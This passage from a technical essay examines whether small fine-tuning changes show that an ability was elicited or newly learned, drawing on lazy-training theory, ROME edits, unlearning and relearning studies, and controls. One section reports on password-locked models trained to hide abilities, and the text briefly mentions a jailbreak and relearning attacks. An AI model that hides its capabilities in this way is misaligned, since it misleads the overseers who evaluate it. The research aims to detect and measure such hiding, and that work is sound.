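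Every network follows its linearized model for the first few steps of training. Training is lazy if the network keeps following it to the end, which happens when the error falls a lot before the gradients have changed much. For squared error, a sufficient condition is

$$\kappa=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll 1$$

where $y$ is the list of target outputs, $Df$ is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $D^2f$ is how quickly that slope changes. If the slope is steep, a short step is enough to reach the targets. If the slope also changes slowly, it is still about the same when the network gets there.

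A model with a single weight shows how this works. Let its output be $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$, with $w$ starting at 1, so the output starts at 0. For a target output of 1, the solution is $w=\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$, and $\kappa$ is $1/(2\alpha)$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Final weight | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1.00005 | 0.005% |

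All three versions fit the target exactly, but the one with the largest scale moves about 8,000 times less than the one with the smallest. Chizat and colleagues proved more generally that if a model's output starts at zero and we multiply the output by $\alpha$, the distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Increasing a network's width can have a similar effect. Under a common way of scaling two-layer networks, $\kappa$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. In *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, Li, Luo and Zhou (2024) extended the theory to very wide networks with many layers and found that the scale of the initial output matters more than how the starting weights are chosen.

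Chizat and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network with 20 hidden neurons, which they trained to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three neurons on 15 data points. When the starting weights were small, the neurons moved a long way and ended up pointing in the same directions as the teacher's three neurons. With large starting weights, they moved only slightly and did not line up with the teacher's neurons, but training error was close to zero in both cases.

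### Fitting coin flips with a 1% update

As an artificial example that can be worked out by hand, suppose a layer has $p=1{,}000{,}000$ features, each randomly +1 or −1 on any given input. The network's output is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts only the weights, not the features. The features come in identical pairs with initial weights of 0.001 and −0.001, so each pair cancels and the output starts at zero for every input. The initial weights have a norm of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times0.001^2}=1$.

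Now flip a coin for each of $n=100$ inputs, and train the network to output +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Let $\Phi$ be the table of feature values, with one row per input, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The update $\Delta$ has to satisfy $\Phi\Delta=y$. Infinitely many updates do, because there are 10,000 times as many weights as labels. But gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution closest to where it started, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) explain in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. That solution is

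$$\Delta=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y,\qquad \|\Delta\|^2=y^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y$$

The matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ holds the dot products between the inputs' feature lists. On the diagonal, each list meets itself, which gives exactly $p$. Everywhere else, the positive and negative products mostly cancel and leave a number of around 1,400, which is negligible next to a million. So $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is almost exactly $p$ times the identity matrix, and

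$$\|\Delta\|\approx\frac{\|y\|}{\sqrt p}=\sqrt{\frac np}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}}=0.01$$

The network predicts all 100 labels correctly after its weights have moved by 1%. With 100 times as many features and the same starting norm, the weights would have to move by only 0.1%.

The features have not changed, so comparing the layer before and after training gives a CKA of exactly 1, an SVCCA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0. A dictionary trained on the base model would describe the activations just as well as before, and a crosscoder would find no difference.

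Yet the network can't have had any information about the labels before training, because they came from coin flips. Its output was zero, which favoured neither label. If we read that as a probability of one half for each label, the chance of getting all 100 right was one in $2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. No realistic number of attempts would have produced all the correct labels, so this is new learning by Li and Liu's definition too.

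### Writing a false fact into a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did something similar in a real language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single fact, for example by making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

ROME edits one feed-forward matrix $W$ in a middle layer. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a lookup table: a vector that represents the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector that carries facts about the subject (the value) comes out. To find the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, they average the matrix's input over 50 short random texts that end with those words. They then use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but still describe the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The edit is

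$$\hat W=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys as small as possible.

The update has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix contains about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights, so more than 99% of the weights don't change. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after editing, up from 22.2% before.

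The 22.2% shows that the model already knew some of these facts, so Meng and colleagues also built a harder collection of false statements, which pretraining text would not have contained. They report that the edits still worked when they reworded the question, and did not change the model's answers about other subjects. CKA on a probe set that never mentions the edited subject would probably stay very close to 1.

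*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to Mamba, a language model that isn't a Transformer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) edited false facts into another model, GPT-J, and reported surprising differences between where a fact seems to be stored and where editing works. This is some evidence against the idea that an edit merely adjusts a stored fact, since an edit can apparently succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact.

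However, the edit only connects things the model already represents, and a single connection contains very little information. It doesn't teach the model what Paris is or what it means for a building to be in a city. The method shows that a tiny update can hold a new fact, but a broad new skill might need a much larger one.

### Does a small update only select what was there?

A good reply to these examples is that a pretrained language model's features aren't random. They represent languages, places, arithmetic and much else. A small update can't have put all of that there, so it must have selected something that pretraining had already built.

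*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares a language model's neural tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning. This kernel is the table of dot products between the model's gradients on different inputs, such as $\Phi\Phi^\top$ in the coin-flip example. The paper found that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. It argues that this suggests fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing feature directions.

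But the same reasoning would classify the coin flips as elicited, because the kernel didn't change at all and the update only reweighted existing features. Those features could have produced any of the $2^{100}$ possible sets of labels with an update of about the same size, so the right labels were already "in" the network only in the sense that the wrong ones were too. Only the training data determined which set the network learned, so the knowledge came from the data.

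The figure of 0.99 may also overstate how similar the kernels are. The cosine between two kernels is CKA without the step that subtracts the means, so it is prone to the same upward bias when there are few inputs.

Selection can produce a useful skill even in a random network, which has no knowledge to begin with. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took image networks with random weights and left those weights unchanged. They gave each connection a score, used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, and trained the scores. The result is a mask that switches off the other connections.

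A large random Wide ResNet-50 masked in this way matched the accuracy of a smaller, normally trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good masks should exist. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$. The number of subnetworks grows so fast with the network's width that this chance soon becomes negligible.

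In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) did the same for translation. They made every layer of a Transformer by applying a different mask to the same set of random weights. The best masked models scored 29.45 BLEU on one translation benchmark and 17.29 on another. With fixed word vectors from a pretrained model, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what ordinary trained Transformers achieved. Existing knowledge helped, especially on the second benchmark, but the models learned a good deal of translation without it.

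A mask can be a large change by some measures. If all the weights are equally large, removing half of them gives a relative weight distance of 71%, so these experiments don't show that a network can learn to recognise photographs while its weights barely change. They do show that "fine-tuning only selected what was there" can be true of a network that had learned nothing. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang adapted BERT with a mask, their evidence for elicitation was that masking failed once they had shuffled the weights, rather than that the original mask worked.

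### Is language-model fine-tuning lazy?

The coin-flip example would matter less in practice if language models hardly ever trained lazily. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million weights, trains this way. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. In each task the model had to fill in a blank, for example by choosing between "great" and "terrible" for a film review.

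They counted training as lazy if it met three conditions:

- A method that uses only the base model's gradients reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning.
- The linearized model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning does.
- The kernel changes by less than a set amount.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the second is lenient, because a task can pass even if the linearized model misses almost half of the gain.

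They also proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy in very wide networks under certain conditions. The main one is that a wide enough pretrained model could already solve the task if given a suitable prompt. This supports the selection argument to some extent, because it means we should expect laziness when the ability is already there. But lazy training doesn't prove that the ability was already there, since the coin-flip network trained lazily without any prior ability.

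The experiments don't show a close match between laziness and prior ability either. The table gives accuracy after training with plain gradient descent on 64 examples per class.

| Task | Base model | After fine-tuning | Using only the base model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Well above chance | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | Near chance | 68.9% | 66.5% |
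| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | Near chance | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Well above chance | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | Well above chance | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The base model's gradients were nearly enough for RTE, where the base model was close to guessing. They fell well short on MNLI and SNLI, where the base model already did much better than chance. Malladi and colleagues describe this as a mystery. A badly worded prompt might have hidden an ability on RTE, so we can't conclude that the model learned that task from nothing. But we also can't infer from lazy training that a base model could already do the task.

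Developers can also make training lazier on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always follow the linearized model. They added a penalty for moving away from the base weights and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA. These are some of their results on SST-2:

| Strength of penalty | Distance from base weights | Gap between outputs and linearized model's | Accuracy |
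|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

With a penalty of 10, the model moved less than a seventh as far as it did with no penalty, and its accuracy was almost the same. Both runs used the same base model and training examples, so the shorter distance is not evidence that more of the ability was already in the base model.

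A small weight distance doesn't guarantee that training was lazy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that stronger penalties bring a model closer to its linearized version. This holds at the strongest settings, but at a penalty strength of 0.5, the gap between the two models was larger than with no penalty, even though the weights had moved much less.

Some recent theory assumes that fine-tuning is lazy. *LARK* (2026) uses this assumption to justify a way of choosing which worked solutions a model should learn from. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends kernel theory to pretrained networks to explain why a few passes through the data are often enough. It is less clear whether large models stay lazy through long training on reasoning or code, since the tests on RoBERTa cover only a small model and short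 classification tasks.

### Small changes that generalize widely

The selection argument is much stronger when a small update also works on new inputs. The coin-flip network's update can't, because nothing the network learned helps it predict the next flip. If we give the same layer one useful feature, a small update can also work on new inputs.

Suppose the labels now follow a real pattern, and the layer has one extra feature that is +100 when the right answer is +1 and −100 when it is −1. This feature's output weight starts at zero, so the network computes the answer but doesn't use it. This is a simple model of a latent ability. The feature accounts for only about 1% of the layer's variance.

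If $s$ is the size of the extra feature, the table of dot products becomes approximately $pI+s^2yy^\top$, and the same derivation as before gives

$$\|\Delta\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{p+ns^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000+100\times100^2}}\approx0.007$$

On a new input, the extra feature moves the output by 0.5 in the right direction. The million random features add noise of less than 0.01, so the network is practically always right.

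| | Coin-flip labels | Labels the layer already computes |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the features | 1 | 1 |
| Relative weight distance | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on the 100 training inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new inputs | 50% | Almost 100% |

CKA can't distinguish the two cases, and the effects of the learning rate and the number of steps could easily hide a difference between 1.0% and 0.7%. Accuracy on new inputs separates the two cases completely.

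Experiments also suggest that lazy networks often generalize poorly when their starting features don't suit the task. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with 50 neurons on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, again using a three-neuron network to produce the target outputs. As they made the starting weights larger and training became lazier, error on new points rose until it matched that of the linearized model. In their lectures, Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a case where lazy training fails on ridge functions, which depend only on the input's position along one direction, while a network that learns features can find that direction.

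Chizat and colleagues also compared lazy and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A wide VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of new pictures correctly after ordinary training but only 61.7% after lazy training. The lazy network got only 61.0% of its training pictures right, so the gap isn't purely a failure to generalize. Chizat and colleagues attribute this poor fit to the linearized model being hard to optimise.

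The same table lists an earlier method based on random features that reached 84.2%. Fixed features can therefore support a skill that generalizes well even without pretraining, at least for small images and with plenty of labelled examples. Wide generalization from only a few examples is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that the base model already had useful features.

A network may learn a new rule that uses features it already has. Suppose an insurer sends all car claims to its northern office and all house claims to its southern one. A language model surely distinguishes cars from houses already, so a handful of examples and a tiny update could teach it to route every future claim correctly. It would still have to learn which office handles which claims from those examples, because the insurer could just as easily have chosen the opposite.

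## How a network can change a lot without learning anything new

A large change is good evidence of new learning only if networks rarely change that much without learning. But some very large changes leave a network's function exactly as it was, and others only switch an existing ability on or off.

### Different weights, same function

The hidden units of a layer have no natural order. If we reorder them and reorder the next layer's weights to match, every unit still sends the same signal to the same places. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) writes this as

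$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^\top$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, $W_1$ and $b_1$ are the layer's weights and offsets, and $W_2$ holds the next layer's weights. Because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, the reordering cancels and the output stays the same for every input.

The weights have nevertheless moved a long way. If they are random with mean zero, almost every row of $W$ lands where an unrelated row used to be, so

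$$\|PW-W\|_F^2=2\|W\|_F^2-2\langle PW,W\rangle\approx2\|W\|_F^2$$

and the relative distance is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Filling the matrix with fresh random numbers of the same size would give the same distance, but would destroy whatever the layer had learned. *Perspective* (2017), a paper on the loss landscapes of neural networks, points out that a more rigorous distance would have to take such symmetries into account.

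We can also multiply a ReLU unit's input weights and offset by any positive $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$ without changing the network's output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes this symmetry alongside reordering. With $c=10$, the relative distance is 9 for the input weights and 0.9 for the output weights. Llama models don't use ReLU, but one of the three matrices in each of their feed-forward layers has no activation function on its output, so the same rescaling works there.

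CKA ignores reordering but not the rescaling of a single unit. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and we make one of them 10 times as large. Linear CKA between the old and new activations is

$$\frac{10^2+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10^4+99}}\approx0.20$$

although the network computes exactly what it did before.

However, fine-tuning rarely reorders units, because swapping two units doesn't improve the network. If their weights move in a straight line to the swapped positions, both units have the same weights at the halfway point. The layer has then effectively lost a unit, which usually makes the network worse.

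*Git Re-Basin* (2022) trained image networks from different random starting weights and reordered the units of one to match the other. For some pairs, the two sets of weights could then be blended in any proportion without raising the loss. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) cites earlier work reporting that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint already lie in a shared region of low loss. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that a single fixed reordering matched two image networks throughout their training, which suggests that units mostly keep their places. Reordering units can change a network's weights a lot without changing what it computes, but it probably doesn't explain why a fine-tuned model is far from its base.

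Rescaling doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps hardly moves the weights along it. But Adam changes the direction of the step by scaling the gradients, and weight decay doesn't depend on the loss. Both can move weights in directions that have no effect.

### Movement that the task doesn't need

Weights would move even if there were nothing to learn. Suppose we fine-tune a model on text that it wrote itself, sampled from its own output probabilities $p_0$. The average gradient at the start is

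$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log p_0(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla p_0(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each batch contains only a few samples, though, so its gradient isn't exactly zero, and Adam turns even a tiny gradient into a step of normal size. Random steps alone can then move a weight of size 0.02 by 4.5%, as calculated earlier. As the weights drift, training starts to pull the output probabilities back, but that pull is weak in directions that hardly affect them.

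Movement in directions that barely affect the outputs can account for most of the distance. Suppose 90% of a model's weights have practically no effect on its outputs, and fine-tuning with Adam moves every weight equally far, giving a relative distance of 4.5%. Returning the ineffective weights to their base values would cut the distance to 1.4% and leave the outputs almost unchanged.

Weight decay can also change the weights with practically no effect on the network's output. Some models, such as Qwen3, normalise the query and key vectors in their attention layers as soon as they compute them, so shrinking the matrices that produce these vectors makes practically no difference to the output. With a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%. Over 100,000 steps, the weights shrink by 63% in total, unless the gradient steps counteract the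 decay. Short fine-tuning runs shrink the weights far less, so this matters mainly for long training at a high learning rate.

Some experiments suggest that much of the movement is unnecessary. For example, the penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used kept RoBERTa much closer to its base weights with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) took models trained to forget particular knowledge and fine-tuned them to match the original model's outputs on other text, while keeping the unwanted knowledge suppressed. The activations generally moved back towards the original model's, and forgetting stayed about the same.

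They call the reversible part of the change "recoverable drift". Undoing it improved some models' performance on other text, so it wasn't always harmless. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some of the change wasn't needed for the goal than that it had no effect. Neither study separates the effects of optimizer noise from those of weight decay.

### Adding the same vector to every activation

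Two standard measures can also disagree completely about the same change. Suppose fine-tuning adds one fixed vector $v$ to every activation $h$ in a layer. Let $v$ be as long as the activations and at right angles to them. The cosine similarity between an old activation and the new one is

$$\frac{h\cdot(h+v)}{\|h\|\,\|h+v\|}=\frac{\|h\|^2}{\|h\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|h\|}\approx0.71$$

which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Linear CKA, on the other hand, is exactly 1, because it subtracts the mean activation and $v$ changes nothing else.

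The table compares several measures for a layer with 4,096 dimensions in a model with 7 billion weights. It assumes the layer has a trainable offset for each dimension, so fine-tuning can add $v$ by changing only those offsets.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.71 |
| Size of the change relative to the base activations | 100% |
| Linear CKA | 1 |
| SVCCA | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after subtracting means | 0 |
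| Share of weights changed | Under 0.0001% |

Klabunde and colleagues note that treating shifted activations as equivalent makes sense if the angles between the activations for different inputs don't matter. In a language model, these angles can matter because the next block usually rescales each vector to a standard length before using it. The shifted vector is 41% longer, so after rescaling, the original content has 71% of its former strength.

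Because $v$ is the same for every input, it can't specify which answer belongs to which question. It could make a model write in French or in a formal style, but only if the later layers can already produce French or formal prose. Galichin and colleagues similarly triggered refusals by adding a single direction. A low cosine similarity may therefore reflect a switch in style or language, even if the model learned nothing new.

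A constant shift doesn't prove elicitation, because the added vector can supply some of the content, as it probably did for the false claim about baking. CKA stays at 1 only if every input gets the same shift. If fine-tuning shifts the activations only for French prompts, CKA can fall sharply, as it did when Davari and colleagues moved a subset of points.

### Knowledge that returns after brief retraining

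Machine unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous instructions. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge is gone after this training. In their main experiments on text, they tried to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, forget a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. One of their methods was gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. They applied up to 100 removal requests in a row, then retrained the model briefly to see whether its performance returned.

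They measured change with CKA, Fisher information and principal components. Their summary measure, mean PCA distance, is equivalent to

$$D=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|C_\ell^\top(\bar h_\ell^{\text{new}}-\bar h_\ell^{\text{orig}})\big\|_2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\bar h_\ell$ is the average activation in layer $\ell$, and the columns of $C_\ell$ are the original model's top two principal directions. It measures how far the average activation has moved, which is exactly what CKA ignores.

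After 100 requests at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, accuracy on the unwanted text had fallen from 78.9% to zero, and the mean PCA distance from the original model was 31.7. The table shows the results of retraining this model on different kinds of text. The percentages in the headings are the amount of retraining text relative to the amount removed.

| Retraining text | Accuracy, 10% | Accuracy, 30% | Accuracy, 60% | Accuracy, 100% | Distance from original, 100% |
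|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unwanted text itself | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 2.2 |
| Related text the model was meant to keep | 0.05% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% | 7.5 |
| Unrelated text | 0.02% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 9.1 |

Retraining on the unwanted text is a weak test because the model can learn the text again. After some runs, it scored 83.8%, higher than the original model's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning improves the model's representations, but direct training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

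The result for unrelated text is more convincing, because such text could hardly have taught the model the removed material. If we treat the unlearned model as the base model and the retraining as fine-tuning, fine-tuning moved the average activation by at least 22.5 (the difference between 31.7 and 9.1), which is a large change, and accuracy rose from zero to 65.7%. These figures alone could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned something new.

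Retraining may have restored mostly general ability, though, rather than specific knowledge. In a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on text the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%, so the unlearned model may have been unable to predict any text properly.

Prompting would not have revealed the remaining ability. Xu and colleagues tried reworded prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples, and accuracy stayed at or below 0.03%. If we judged the model only by what it produced in a limited number of attempts, as Li and Liu propose, we would probably conclude that it lacked the ability and that retraining created it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes another way to detect a remaining ability, which is to measure how quickly the model relearns it. In an earlier experiment, researchers made a model that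 once had an ability behave like one that had never encountered it, but the first model still relearned it faster.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested for specific knowledge more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the 80%. On cybersecurity questions, one unlearning method had cut accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After retraining, accuracy was 54.6%, so the model must have kept most of its knowledge of the facts left out of retraining.

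They also found that unlearning mainly moves activations along the directions with the most variance, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that movement. They explain this with a linearized model, in which retraining for $T$ steps reverses a share of roughly

$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T}$$

of the movement along direction $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change in one direction, it has undone only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

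CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions, so if Xiao and colleagues are right, it is most sensitive to the changes that are easiest to undo and may miss the more durable ones. They used this idea to direct the unlearning method at low-variance directions. This lowered accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%, but it helped much more in combination with another technique.

### When a larger change did predict lasting loss

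The measures had some success at separating suppressed knowledge from lasting damage. Xu and colleagues found that, with the retraining budget and type of data held fixed, large PCA distances predicted poor recovery, while CKA near 1 indicated that the loss was reversible. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the two cases, because it could be near zero in both. The table shows some of their results from retraining models on the unwanted text. NPO is an unlearning method that treats the unwanted text as a bad answer.

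| Model | Method | Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Gradient ascent | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0% | 31.7 | 78.2% |
| Yi-6B | Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 75.2% | 25.9 | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 48.4% | 40.4 | 77.0% |
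| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0% | 2.6 | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 33.9 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 20.6% | 1.3 | 43.6% |

After unlearning, both versions of Yi-6B had almost no accuracy left, but only the one that had moved less recovered. The distance therefore predicted recovery when accuracy couldn't. The learning rate would have predicted it equally well, so the distance is most useful to someone who doesn't know how the model was trained.

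No single threshold of mean PCA distance predicts recovery in all the models. Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40.4, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. This may be partly because the distance isn't divided by the size of the activations. But even within one model, a larger distance doesn't always mean less recovery. Llama recovered fully from a distance of 2.6 after gradient ascent, but only partly from 1.3 after NPO. Distance is also a poor predictor of the immediate loss of ability, since Qwen3-14B still had 75.2% accuracy at 25.9 and Llama had none at 2.6.

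CKA gave similarly mixed results in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), which tested whether unlearning harmful behaviour in text carried over to images, and vice versa, in models that process both. In five of six cases, a lower CKA went with a stronger effect. In the sixth, unlearning on text cut the success rate of harmful image prompts from 86% to 1%, yet CKA on those images stayed at 0.95.

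In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's loss to each weight. They applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained 11 of the resulting models. Models whose sensitivity changed more on the unwanted material tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65, whereas Xu and colleagues had earlier found less recovery after larger changes.

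The two findings are compatible. Three of the 11 models had hardly changed and had lost almost nothing, so there was little to recover. Five had changed mainly on the unwanted subject and related material, and they regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The other three had also changed a lot on general text, and they regained at most 1.2 points. Recovery can therefore be low after either a very small or a very large change.

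Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a change in sensitivity may mean that knowledge was removed, that it was suppressed, or that the model now reaches it by a different route. In their results, a larger change in sensitivity did not always come with a larger loss of ability. On related subjects that the model was supposed to keep, such as virology and computer security, one method changed sensitivity by 17.8% and lowered accuracy by 6.6%, while another changed sensitivity by only 6.0% but lowered accuracy by 27.9%.

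A model can successfully unlearn something without becoming more like a model that never learned it. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared unlearned image models with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted images. Successful unlearning did not necessarily bring a model closer to the retrained one, as measured by CKA.

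## Controls that would make a change score informative

To use a change score as evidence, we need to know how often elicitation produces that score and how often new learning does. Suppose that 90% of elicitation runs leave only a small change, and so do 80% of new-learning runs. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is then $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125. If elicitation and new learning seemed equally likely beforehand, a small change raises the probability of elicitation to

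$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8}\approx53\%$$

Elicitation nearly always leaves a small change in this example, yet seeing one moves the estimate by only 3 points. The result depends heavily on how often new learning also leaves a small change:

| Elicitation runs with a small change | New-learning runs with a small change | Probability of elicitation after a small change | After a large change |
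|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

Adding more measures helps only a little. If CKA, weight distance and sparsity each had a ratio of 1.125 and were independent, three small changes together would raise the probability to 59%. But they aren't independent, because a low learning rate makes all three changes small.

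If researchers already know whether the model had the ability in each run, about 20 runs with the ability and 20 without it would be enough to tell a rate of 90% from a rate of 20%. Reliably telling 90% from 80% would take about 200 of each.

### Abilities the model certainly has

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to give good answers with the password and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, without it. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

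On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the password-locked ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually restored ability in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

RL worked without demonstrations, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in maths, where a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produced a correct solution that could be rewarded.

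Greenblatt and colleagues report accuracy but not how far the weights or activations moved. We can't assume that the network changed little just because there was little training data. When training on a single demonstration, they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept whichever worked best. Their optimizer, Lion, moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate at each step, however small the gradient. At their learning rate of $1.5\times10^{-6}$, 1,024 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.0015, which is nearly 8% of a weight of size 0.02.

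Locked models aren't perfect stand-ins for models with naturally latent abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a hidden ability may be unusually easy to bring out in their locked models, because they trained those models to perform well with the password. The locking method also affected how much data unlocking took. In small networks trained on a toy task, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the network learned the task and the lock together from the start as when they added the lock later.

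Training on the weak model's bad answers also slightly raised accuracy on two of four tasks, so almost any training may partly undo some locks. A control run on bad answers, with the same number of steps, would show how much of the recovery and the measured change does not depend on good demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced another way to train models that reveal an ability only when given a password. Measuring change in models locked by each method would show whether the score depends on how the ability was locked.

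### Content that is certainly new

To measure new learning, researchers can train a model on made-up content. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA updates on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it must have stored at least 404 bits about it, because earlier knowledge could not have helped it predict random tokens.

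In one experiment, a rank-1 update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, stored 54% of the bits in 3,200 sequences, or about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes). The update had 550,000 trainable numbers, about a thousandth of the model's size. An update can therefore have the lowest possible rank in every matrix and still hold a lot of content that is certainly new.

An update can store information even if the base model has no useful features. With a trainable scale on the output, an update to a small random network stored 3.23 bits per trained number, compared with 2.96 for an update to a pretrained network of the same design.

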